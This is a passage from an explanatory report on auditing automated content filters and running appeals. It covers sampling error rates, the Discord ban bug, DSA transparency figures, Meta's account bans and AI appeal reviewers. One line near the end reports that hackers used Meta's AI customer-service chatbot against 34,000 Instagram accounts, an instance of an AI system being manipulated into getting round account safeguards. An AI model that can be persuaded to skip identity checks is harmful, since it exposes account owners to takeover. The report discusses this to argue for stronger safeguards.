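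The right response also depends on who is at risk. In its 2025 *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A Polk County student who writes about suicide on a school account may face a compulsory psychiatric examination. For some users a police visit could make a crisis worse, so W may be large even when the filter has classified the message correctly. But a service that rules out the police still needs somebody who can respond in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

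### When recipients stop checking

The recipient of a scam or phishing message is often the last person who can prevent the harm. They can check the address on a suspicious email or phone the supposed sender, but this takes time, and a recipient who trusts the filter has less reason to do it.

Ball, Bono and colleagues (2022) analyse this as a game in *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers*. The filter blocks or delivers each message. The recipient decides how carefully to check what arrives, where getting more reliable information takes more effort, then accepts or ignores the message. The recipient accepts everything unchecked if malicious messages are rare enough among those delivered, ignores everything if they are common enough, and finds checking worthwhile only in between.

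A better filter never leaves the operator or the recipient worse off when the number of attacks is fixed and the operator cares about the recipient's time as well as errors. A small improvement makes no difference, though, if recipients still ignore everything the filter delivers, or if the filter is still so poor that delivering every message is better than acting on its verdicts. But an operator that cares only about errors can gain by delivering doubtful messages and leaving recipients to check them.

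The results get worse when the attacker can choose how many malicious messages to send. Suppose recipients check nothing as long as malicious messages make up no more than 1 percent of those delivered. Above 1 percent, they start checking and fewer attacks succeed, so the attacker sends just enough to keep the share at 1 percent. The table compares a filter too poor to use with one that catches 90 percent of malicious messages and wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate ones.

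| Per 1,000 legitimate messages sent | Service delivers everything | Service uses the better filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate messages delivered | 1,000 | 980 |
| Malicious messages sent | 10 | 99 |
| Malicious messages blocked | 0 | 89 |
| Malicious messages delivered and accepted | 10 | 10 |

The service could report that the better filter blocks 89 attacks, but recipients accept as many malicious messages as before and lose 20 legitimate ones. The service can't go back to delivering everything, because using the filter is the better choice when 99 malicious messages are arriving. Ball and colleagues prove that a large enough improvement to a poor filter can leave both the service and its recipients worse off in this way.

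This is a theoretical result, and it depends on attackers being able to send ten times as many messages with almost no extra effort or expense. That is plausible for phishing, but a suicidal user or a would-be school shooter doesn't write more messages because the filter has improved. The model also treats all recipients as identical and assumes they reduce their checking only as far as is sensible, while real people may reduce it further. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the tool wrongly clear a malicious email were much more likely to miss the threat than those who saw no verdict. The trial supports the idea that people check less when they trust a filter, but it didn't test whether attackers respond by sending more messages.

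If attackers adapt, making messages easier to check can help more than improving the filter. For example, a bank could show customers the real name on the account they are about to pay. In the model, easier checking lowers the share of malicious messages that recipients will tolerate before they start checking. If that share fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the attacker would get about one message through the same filter instead of ten.

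## Auditing a filter in use

A service that blocks more attacks than last year may have a better filter, or it may just be receiving more attacks. To find out, the operator has to measure the filter's errors on current messages, including those nobody has complained about.

### What complaints can show

Complaints come only from people who notice an error and bother to report it. Some wrongly blocked senders give up, and the victim of a missed scam may not discover it for weeks. Reading the flagged messages reveals wrongful blocks but not the harmful messages the filter missed.

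In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy uses Meta's published figures to illustrate the problem. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Some of the extra actions were therefore probably mistakes, but outsiders can't work out how many, because some people are much more willing to appeal than others.

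Complaints do set a minimum for the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts after promising that no more than 3 percent of its removals would be wrong. If it then reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, and those reversals are correct, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2 percent of the reversals were mistaken or made for some other reason, such as goodwill.

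Confirmed reports set an upper limit on recall in the same way. If users' reports lead the platform to remove another 140,000 posts that it had wrongly left up, its recall was at most 87.7 percent, even if all one million original removals were correct. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, stress that a low count is not evidence of accuracy. A platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals.

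### Sampling blocked and delivered messages

To estimate the error rates, the operator needs random samples:

1. Choose a period and list every message in it, with what actually happened to each one.
2. Draw one random sample from the blocked messages and another from the delivered ones.
3. Mix the samples and have people label them without seeing the filter's verdict or score.
4. Multiply each result by the number of messages that each sampled message represents.
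5. Report every estimate with an interval.

In the opening example, the filter blocks 10,940 of a million messages. Suppose the operator samples 1,000 of those blocks and finds 87 harmful messages. The estimated precision is 8.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 7.0 to 10.5 percent. At that rate, the filter correctly blocked about 950 messages and wrongly blocked about 9,990.

Hiding the filter's verdict from labellers matters most for delivered messages. Labellers who trusted the filter when it cleared a message, as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial tended to, would make it look better than it is.

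### When the sample contains no misses

Suppose the operator also samples 3,000 delivered messages and finds none harmful. If 0.1 percent of delivered messages were harmful, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the sample therefore rules out only rates above 0.1 percent, so up to 1,000 of every million delivered messages could still be harmful. When a sample contains no harmful messages, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at this confidence level.

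| Harmful messages found in 3,000 | Best estimate per million | 95% upper limit per million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 667 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 1,667 | 3,500 |

This is a weak result for a service with few harmful messages. The filter in the example correctly blocked about 950 harmful messages and might have missed up to 990, so its recall could be anywhere from 49 to 100 percent. It actually missed 50, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 86 percent of the time.

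Labelling mistakes can also swamp a rare event. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1 percent and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless items as harmful, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. The operator can correct for this if it knows the labeller's recall, r, and false-positive rate, f:

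true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

If a labeller has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a measured rate of 0.19 percent harmful messages corresponds to a true rate of 0.10 percent. In the opening example, where 0.005 percent of delivered messages are harmful, the same labeller would report about 22 false misses for every real one. A second person should therefore check every miss that an audit finds.

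Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling, which cuts the cost per label by about 95 percent, and people check a random sample of its labels. But an AI labeller may make the same mistakes as the filter (see the section on wrongful blocks). Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that figures reported to regulators need human labels for this reason.

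### Sampling where errors are likely

An operator can find more misses by sampling more heavily from delivered messages with high scores. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 10,000 delivered messages that came closest to being blocked. The operator labels 2,000 of these and 3,000 of the other 979,060, and finds eight misses, all among the 2,000.

Each high-scoring message in the sample represents five messages, and each low-scoring message represents 326. The eight misses were all high-scoring, so they represent 40 misses, with an interval from about 17 to 79. If the operator treated the 5,000 messages as one random sample, the estimate would be about 1,580, over 30 times too high.

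The operator has again found no misses in a sample of 3,000 low-scoring messages, so there could still be up to about 980 misses among the low-scoring messages. Sampling high scores shows how many harmful messages the filter nearly caught and what they look like. It reveals little about harmful messages that the filter confidently scores as harmless, so the operator has to keep sampling low scores too.

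Pinterest bases an item's chance of selection on its views multiplied by its risk score, then divides each result by that chance. This put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the method narrowed the interval by about 46 percent. Relying much more heavily on the scores made the interval nearly three times wider than this narrowed one, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

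Wei and colleagues tested a similar method on 1.7 million news comments screened by a crude keyword filter. The filter was almost 95 percent accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They grouped the unfiltered comments by a classifier's score and used a small pilot sample to decide how many to label in each group, which reduced the labelling by up to half. A poor classifier would have reduced it less, but would not have biased the result.

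The same approach works for small groups of senders. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked 10.5 percent of legitimate messages from 5 percent of senders and 0.5 percent from everyone else. If an auditor samples 1,000 legitimate messages from each group, about 105 and 5 of them will be wrongful blocks. The raw average is 5.5 percent, but weighting the groups by size gives the correct overall rate of 1 percent. The small group's own rate has an interval of 8.6 to 12.4 percent, which is narrow enough to reveal a problem.

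### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of emails for evidence. They use an elusion test, which measures the share of relevant documents in a random sample of those the search discarded. This share is called the elusion rate. The same test on a message filter would sample the messages it delivered.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. In a 2023 patent dispute between two American companies, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. Favro calculated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that about 530 relevant documents might remain among 662,502. Because that estimate rests on only two relevant documents, its 95 percent interval runs from about 70 to 2,000. By comparison, Deal Genius had handed over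 54 documents from the searches under test.

The other side then proposed one more search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant. Favro thought their absence from the sample cast doubt on the test. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten, and the test had already suggested that hundreds of relevant documents remained. The follow-up search was still worthwhile, and Favro rightly ordered another.

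After an audit, an operator can search the other delivered messages for misses like those in the audit sample. The operator should leave these additional misses out of the estimated rate of misses, because they don't come from a random sample.

The elusion rate is also a poor substitute for recall. A filter that delivered every message in the opening example would have an elusion rate of only 0.1 percent, but its recall would be zero. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted, because if some of those were irrelevant, the search found fewer relevant documents than it seemed to.

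### Checks between audits

An operator can also compare a new filter with the old one by running both on live messages while acting only on the old filter's decisions. Labellers need to review only the messages on which the filters disagree, since the filters are either both right or both wrong about each of the others.

Suppose that, out of a million messages, the new filter blocks 4,000 that the old one delivers and delivers 6,000 that the old one blocks. The operator labels 500 from each group and finds 10 harmful messages in the first and 5 in the second. The new filter therefore catches about 80 harmful messages that the old one misses, but misses about 60 that the old one catches. It also makes about 2,020 fewer wrongful blocks. The fall in wrongful blocks is clear, but the net gain of 20 harmful messages caught could easily be due to chance, because the interval for the 80 runs from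 38 to 147 and the interval for the 60 runs from 19 to 140.

Testing the filter on a fixed set of messages with known answers shows whether an update has made it worse on familiar cases. Pinterest runs such tests on its labelling model and refreshes the tests as content changes. Developers may tune a filter to a test they know, so the operator should withhold some of the answers from them.

Alarms on the daily number of blocked messages can catch faults between tests. If a filter blocks about 10,940 messages a day, chance alone rarely moves the total by more than 3 percent. Real traffic varies more, so it makes sense to compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. But a fault in one rule can be too small to notice in the total. If a rule goes from 20 blocks a day to 200, the total rises by only 1.6 percent.

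Separate alarms for each rule, language and action would catch that, but would also raise more false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if 100 independent checks each have a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 92 percent chance of at least one. Pinterest alerts an engineer when a weekly average moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect, typically 5 to 6.5 percent. Staff then have the same items labelled again before accepting that the change is real.

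To trace a fault, the operator needs a log that records, for each decision, the versions of the filter, prompt and policy, the score and threshold, any rule that matched, the reviewer's verdict and the action taken. The operator can also use the log to find every message that a faulty version blocked and reverse those decisions together, along with any penalties on the senders' accounts.

Reversing every block in a faulty batch can release harmful messages. At the prices given earlier, blocking is worthwhile if more than about 1 percent of the messages are harmful. So if 5 percent of the messages in a faulty batch are harmful, the operator should run the batch through a repaired filter before releasing any of them.

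### The Discord fault

In 2026, the chat service Discord banned thousands of people for uploading harmless images. Users reported bans over chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the explanation Discord posted on X. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material, and a staff member reviews every match. The software was supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The bug also kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user.

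Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement, plus 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave the figures as about 8,000 and 200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates the company's acknowledgement to 7 July. Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a community note on X that disputes this.

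The human reviewers reached the right decision, but this didn't prevent the harm. An audit of the filter's verdicts might have found nothing unusual, because false matches were expected and the failure happened afterwards. An audit should therefore start from what happened to each message or account.

An alarm on total bans might have missed the fault too, because there were only between 120 and 240 mistaken bans a day on a service with over 200 million monthly users. A better alarm would count accounts that are still banned after a reviewer has cleared them. That number should be zero, so a single case would set off the alarm. A similar alarm could count bans that took effect before anyone had reviewed the match. Either alarm could have exposed the fault in May.

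The bans were at least safe to reverse together, since staff had already cleared the accounts.

### What platforms have to publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy figures by official language. A common template now has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

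The Act doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could re-check a random sample of removals, or could count every removal that nobody successfully appealed as correct. Under the second method, granting fewer appeals raises the platform's reported accuracy. The Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can report poor accuracy without breaking a commitment.

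Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

If a platform's three overall figures come from the same test, they also reveal what share of the test items broke the rules:

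share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 + recall ÷ precision − 2 × recall)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. The results are approximate because some platforms rounded heavily.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
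| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The figures therefore can't be compared between platforms. Facebook's low recall may come from a test on something like ordinary posts, while TikTok's high recall seems to come from a test in which nearly everything broke the rules. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of items, though averaging results from several countries could produce them. YouTube probably counted something different from the others, since its recall would otherwise mean that its filters miss almost every violation.

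Precision also depends on the base rate. With the error rates implied by X's figures, precision would fall from 99.8 percent to about 63 percent if only 1 percent of posts broke the rules. A platform's figures can still show progress over time if the platform describes its method and keeps it the same.

The platforms' other records don't always match their reports. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative under its terms, excluding ads, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the EU's database of individual decisions. X marked nearly all its decisions in that database as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

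### Independent audits

The Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of its most significant innovations, because outsiders previously could not verify what platforms disclosed. Audit results are improving, but KPMG (2026) lists content moderation and transparency reporting among the remaining weaknesses. Davy says the first audit reports barely address how to measure whether moderation works.

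Researchers can check whether a platform's disclosures agree with each other, as *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does for Instagram. This can expose bad records, but two reports can agree and still be wrong, so outsiders need the messages themselves to measure errors.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, which makes it possible to audit its filters in use. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 10.6 million labels from 2025 and used the delay between a post and its label to infer which labels were automated. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness, which suggests that software applied the pornography labels and people were involved in the rudeness labels. Bluesky's transparency report largely confirmed the pattern.

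A short delay between a post and its label is stronger evidence of automation than a long delay is of human review. Nobody can review millions of posts within seconds, but an automatic label can arrive late, for example after a user's report. For sexual drawings, the median delay was 10.8 days, even though Bluesky reported no manual labelling in 2025. An earlier report said this label mostly followed appeals against automated mistakes.

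The researchers also labelled 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of these, a recall of 22 percent, but with so few harmful posts the 95 percent interval is about 9 to 42 percent. To learn what the automated system missed, they examined 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 36 harmful. The image classifier's score was below Bluesky's threshold for 22 of these. For the other 14, the classifier had detected features that none of Bluesky's rules used.

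To measure precision, Singh and colleagues checked about 111 posts for each of nine labels and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7 percent of them. They agreed on every post labeled as pornography, which made up about 70 percent of all posts that Bluesky gave these labels, so weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95 percent. Precision for rudeness was only 51 percent, although the annotators often couldn't see the post that a reply was answering.

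## Notice, appeal and correction

An audit estimates how many messages a filter wrongly blocks, but it directly helps only the senders whose messages are in the sample. Other wrongly blocked senders have to appeal. An appeal can also add information the filter didn't have, because senders know what they meant.

### A working appeal, step by step

Suppose a bakery sells gift vouchers on a social network, and a filter wrongly flags one of its offers as a scam and suspends the account.

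After locking an account, the service first has to notify the owner. A useful notice identifies the post, the rule and the penalty, and explains how to appeal and by when. An owner told only that the account broke the rules can't tell which of several hundred posts to defend. The notice should also disclose whether software made the decision. The service has to send it by email or text message, because the owner can no longer log in.

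The owner needs to see the evidence, which here is the voucher post. The service can withhold the filter's score and threshold, because they would help scammers adjust their wording but wouldn't help a baker explain a voucher.

While the appeal is open, the service hides the account but keeps everything in it, including followers and customers' messages. If it deletes them, winning the appeal is worth little. The service has to keep the data until every stage of review is over. For example, if users have six months to complain and an outside review then takes two months, it needs to keep the data for at least eight months.

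The faster the harm grows, the shorter the deadline for a decision should be. The service also has to decide what happens if it misses the deadline. Restoring the account automatically gives the service a reason to decide on time, and is reasonable for a bakery's account. An account suspected of breaching sanctions should go to a senior reviewer instead.

Someone who took no part in the first decision then reads the post, the rule and the owner's explanation. This reviewer needs enough time to check, for example, that the bakery exists.

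If the owner wins the appeal, the service has to undo every effect of the mistake by reopening the account, restoring the post, cancelling the strike and lifting any limits on linked accounts. Somebody should check that these changes have worked, since a bug at Discord kept bans in place after staff had cleared the users. The service also records the decision so that the same voucher doesn't trigger another suspension.

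Finally, the operator looks for the cause of the mistake and searches for other blocks that share it, because most of those senders won't have appealed. If a reviewer has wrongly added a picture to a bank of forbidden images, removing it and restoring every copy helps far more people than the original appeal did. The voucher post can also go into the training data. But people who appeal are not a random sample of those the filter blocks, and some are scammers, so the operator should combine these cases with randomly chosen ones.

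### When a reported message stays up

People who report a message need a way to appeal too. Suppose a woman reports a threat, the filter scores it as harmless and the service leaves it up. The service should tell her what it decided, why, and how to contest the decision. She may know something that changes the meaning of the message, such as that the sender has been waiting outside her office.

When the person who reported a message appeals a decision to leave it up, delay hurts her, so threats need the shortest deadlines. If she wins, the service removes the message, and the sender is then entitled to a notice and an appeal. One internal appeal for each side is a sensible limit, because the dispute could otherwise continue indefinitely. The service should not tell the sender who made the report unless the sender cannot answer the case without knowing.

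Organised groups can file hundreds of reports against someone they dislike, so the reviewer should judge what the message says and ignore how many people complained.

### When notice would warn an offender

Immediate notice can do harm. If a bank tells a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering, the customer can move the money and destroy records. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit an offence by revealing such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Telling a stalker that the police have his messages could endanger his victim.

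In these cases, the service should delay the notice rather than cancel it. A named person approves the delay, records the reason and sets a date to reconsider it. When the danger has passed, the sender gets the full notice and the usual time to appeal, counted from that day. Until then the sender can't contest the decision, so a second member of staff should check it.

Silence can also alert a customer to an investigation. A customer whose payment hasn't arrived will phone the bank, so staff need a prepared answer that is true but reveals nothing about the report.

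### Meta's account bans

If users' reports are right, Meta's bans in 2026 went wrong at nearly every step. In March, the company announced that AI would take over more of its enforcement in the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) said people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, and a policy page updated the same day gives people the final decision. But Constantin, drawing on New York Times reporting, writes that Meta planned to have AI handle appeals and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work.

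That same month, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but never identified the post at fault, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal, told her it would permanently delete all her information and ruled out another review.

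Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the Times intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned him again days later over copyright, then reinstated him.

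More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. When the Times raised five bans, Meta replied that they came from older tools. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta did not say in its reply whether a person or a program refused the appeals, or why a reviewer who could look at the whole account didn't notice the mistake.

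*Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human after killing her accounts* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account with 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, according to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026). She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled her accounts, though Ault suspects someone had tried to hack them.

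Human review does not necessarily correct a mistaken ban. In a 2025 case that the BBC investigated and Slashdot summarised, a moderator double-checked a man's Instagram ban and confirmed it. Instagram later restored his account and apologised, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

### What the Oversight Board found

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, and agreed with the ban. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either threat promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and the Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

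The Board thought the delay was unfair to the account holder as well, because earlier action might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no penalty between that and a permanent ban. The Board suggested stopping such users from posting for a set period. It also found that two pages of Meta's published rules contradict each other on whether users lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes or after ten.

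More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms. Many came from people who said they had lost accounts without an explanation they could understand, and some said that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to:

- give written reasons, perhaps with a tag such as "it's satire",
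- see their past violations and the status of their appeal, even after a permanent ban,
- find out what part automation or a government request played in the decision.

The Board also wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation is enough to end an account.

These are guiding principles, because the Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. Its charter doesn't yet let it hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. The comments are useful evidence of how appeals fail, but they can't show how often, since people whose appeals went well had little reason to write.

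### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already requires much of this in the EU. Under Article 17, hosting services must give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when removing a post or suspending an account. The statement has to include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. It should identify the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary.

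The Act allows some exceptions. Senders of deceptive bulk advertising get no statement of reasons. Article 9 lets an authority that orders a removal decide when the service tells the user, which helps to avoid warning a suspect. If a service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, Article 18 requires it to inform the police or courts.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, whether they wrote the post or reported it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act doesn't specify how much the staff have to do. Software can still make the first decision alone. Small companies are exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17.

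Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The platform pays most of the cost, and the user pays little or nothing. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but both sides must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court.

EUbusiness reported the European Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If so, the decision on appeal would rest on the same information as the first. Meta has since promised more accessible tools for reporting content and making complaints, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

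The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta gave users inadequate tools to report scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). Meta can still contest the finding. According to Notebookcheck, Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about platforms that restricted an account or post without properly explaining why.

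### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, has published detailed results in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, mainly about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. About 12,400 were eligible. The table shows the cases in which its staff saw the content and judged it against the platform's own rules.

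| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left reported content up | about 2,150 | 63% |
| Left up content reported as hate speech (included above) | 1,433 | 70% |
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

For hate speech, the Centre disagreed with TikTok in 83 percent of cases, Instagram in 74 percent, Facebook in 61 percent and YouTube in 58 percent.

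In these disputes, the Centre found about 1,000 posts that broke a platform's own hate speech rules and had stayed up after somebody reported them. This doesn't mean that platforms wrongly leave up 70 percent of the hate speech that people report, because users are more likely to pursue cases they expect to win, and campaign groups sent in large batches of disputes. Three groups that focus on hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68 percent of them.

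The Centre couldn't review most disputes. Of its roughly 10,300 decisions, 7,378 were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the content. Most of these concerned suspended accounts, which the Centre can't see inside, whereas it can sometimes review a post that is still online by following the link. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, and its chief executive said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* that they often blame "operational limitations".

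Winning by default may change nothing, since nobody has examined the case and the platform doesn't have to act. Default decisions also make the statistics easy to misread. The Centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it reviewed, but the figure would be 88 percent if it included defaults.

Platforms often seem not to follow the Centre's decisions, although they don't consistently tell it what they did. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's picture, and TikTok carried out a decision about a Romanian user's suspended account. But among the disputes from the three campaign groups, the Centre knows of only a handful in which the platform followed its decision. In the rest, platforms rejected the decision or didn't respond. Decisions took an average of 65 days, and by then most people who would ever see a hateful post had probably seen it.

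### What an overturn rate can show

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 messages. The senders of 500 appeal, and reviewers reverse 250 of those blocks. The overturn rate is 50 percent, but this doesn't mean that half of all the blocks were wrong.

If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, 250 of the appealed blocks were wrongful and 250 were correct. Nobody has checked the other 9,500 blocks, so the total number of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from 250, if all the unchecked blocks were correct, to 9,750, if none were. That is 2.5 to 97.5 percent of all blocks. Mistakes by the reviewers would widen the range.

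The operator can quickly narrow the range for the number of wrongful blocks by checking a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed. If it checks 400 and finds 20 wrongful ones, the best estimate is 475 wrongful blocks among the 9,500 unappealed ones and 725 in total. The 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 540 to 970.

The overturn rate is just as unreliable for judging the appeals process. The table compares three processes for the same filter, which has made 10,000 blocks, 1,000 of them wrongful. All the reversals are correct.

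| Appeals process | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrongful blocks corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few senders know they can appeal | 500 | 250 | 50% | 25% |
| Clear notice and careful review | 3,200 | 800 | 25% | 80% |
| Clear notice and careless review | 3,200 | 160 | 5% | 16% |

The careful process corrects by far the most mistakes but has only the second-highest overturn rate. A company could also lower its overturn rate from 25 to 5 percent by reviewing appeals badly, then present the drop as proof that its filter had improved. The share of wrongful blocks corrected is a better measure, but calculating it requires auditing the blocks that nobody appealed.

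### Letting AI decide appeals

An AI system can decide an appeal within seconds, at any hour and in languages that the staff don't speak. This helps a business that would otherwise lose sales every day while waiting weeks for a person to decide. Because each decision costs so little, the operator also has less reason to discourage appeals.

An AI that decides appeals may repeat the first mistake, as Meta's system did when it used a classifier score to reject the appeal over the post from Al-Shifa Hospital. Using a different model for appeals may not solve this. In the earlier example of two filters with correlated errors, the second would uphold about 51 percent of the first one's wrongful blocks.

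Suppose 1,000 people appeal against account bans, and half of the bans are wrong. An AI reviews the appeals and repeats 51 percent of the mistakes, so it restores 245 of the 500 wrongly banned accounts. It also restores 25 accounts that deserved the ban. If its refusals are final, 255 people wrongly lose their accounts. If a person reviews every refusal and recognises nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, that number falls to about 26. The reviewer reads 730 cases instead of 1,000, and 245 wrongly banned people get their accounts back almost at once.

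It therefore seems sensible to let the AI restore accounts but not refuse appeals, as long as mistakenly restoring an abusive account does limited harm. Where misses do great harm, a person also has to approve most restorations. At the prices used earlier, the AI should release a message on its own only if the chance that it is harmful is below about 1 percent. In the EU, Article 20 makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour, so a platform would probably have to run the automatic check before the formal complaint begins.

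An AI reviewer is more likely to correct a filter's mistake if it gets information the filter lacked, such as the account owner's explanation or a login record that suggests a hacker. But dishonest users can submit explanations too. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. An AI that can restore accounts therefore needs an identity check that users can't persuade it to skip.

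Before giving an AI any power over appeals, the operator can run it on several hundred appeals that careful reviewers have already decided, and count how many wrongful blocks it would have confirmed. If the AI later refuses some appeals on its own, people should keep checking a random sample of those refusals.

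## Choosing the level of oversight for a service

A good appeals process lets a service rely more on automatic blocks, because the service can reverse many of the mistaken ones. But an appeal doesn't help a patient whose urgent message nobody read, so the right level of oversight also depends on what the messages are about.

### Five levels

The table lists five levels of oversight and the conditions that justify each. When a person decides every block, the filter can only flag or label a message, which still goes through while it waits for review.

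| Level | Error costs | Reversibility | Time available | Volume | Measured accuracy | Errors that fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and final | A wrongful block costs less than handling an appeal | The sender can easily try again | Seconds | Too high for people | Very few blocks are wrong | No sender loses many messages |
| Automatic with appeal | Reviewing blocks first costs more than the mistakes it prevents | Staff can undo a block within hours | Seconds or minutes | Too high to review every block | Share of wrong blocks is below review cost ÷ wrongful-block cost | Rare, and repeated blocks go to a person |
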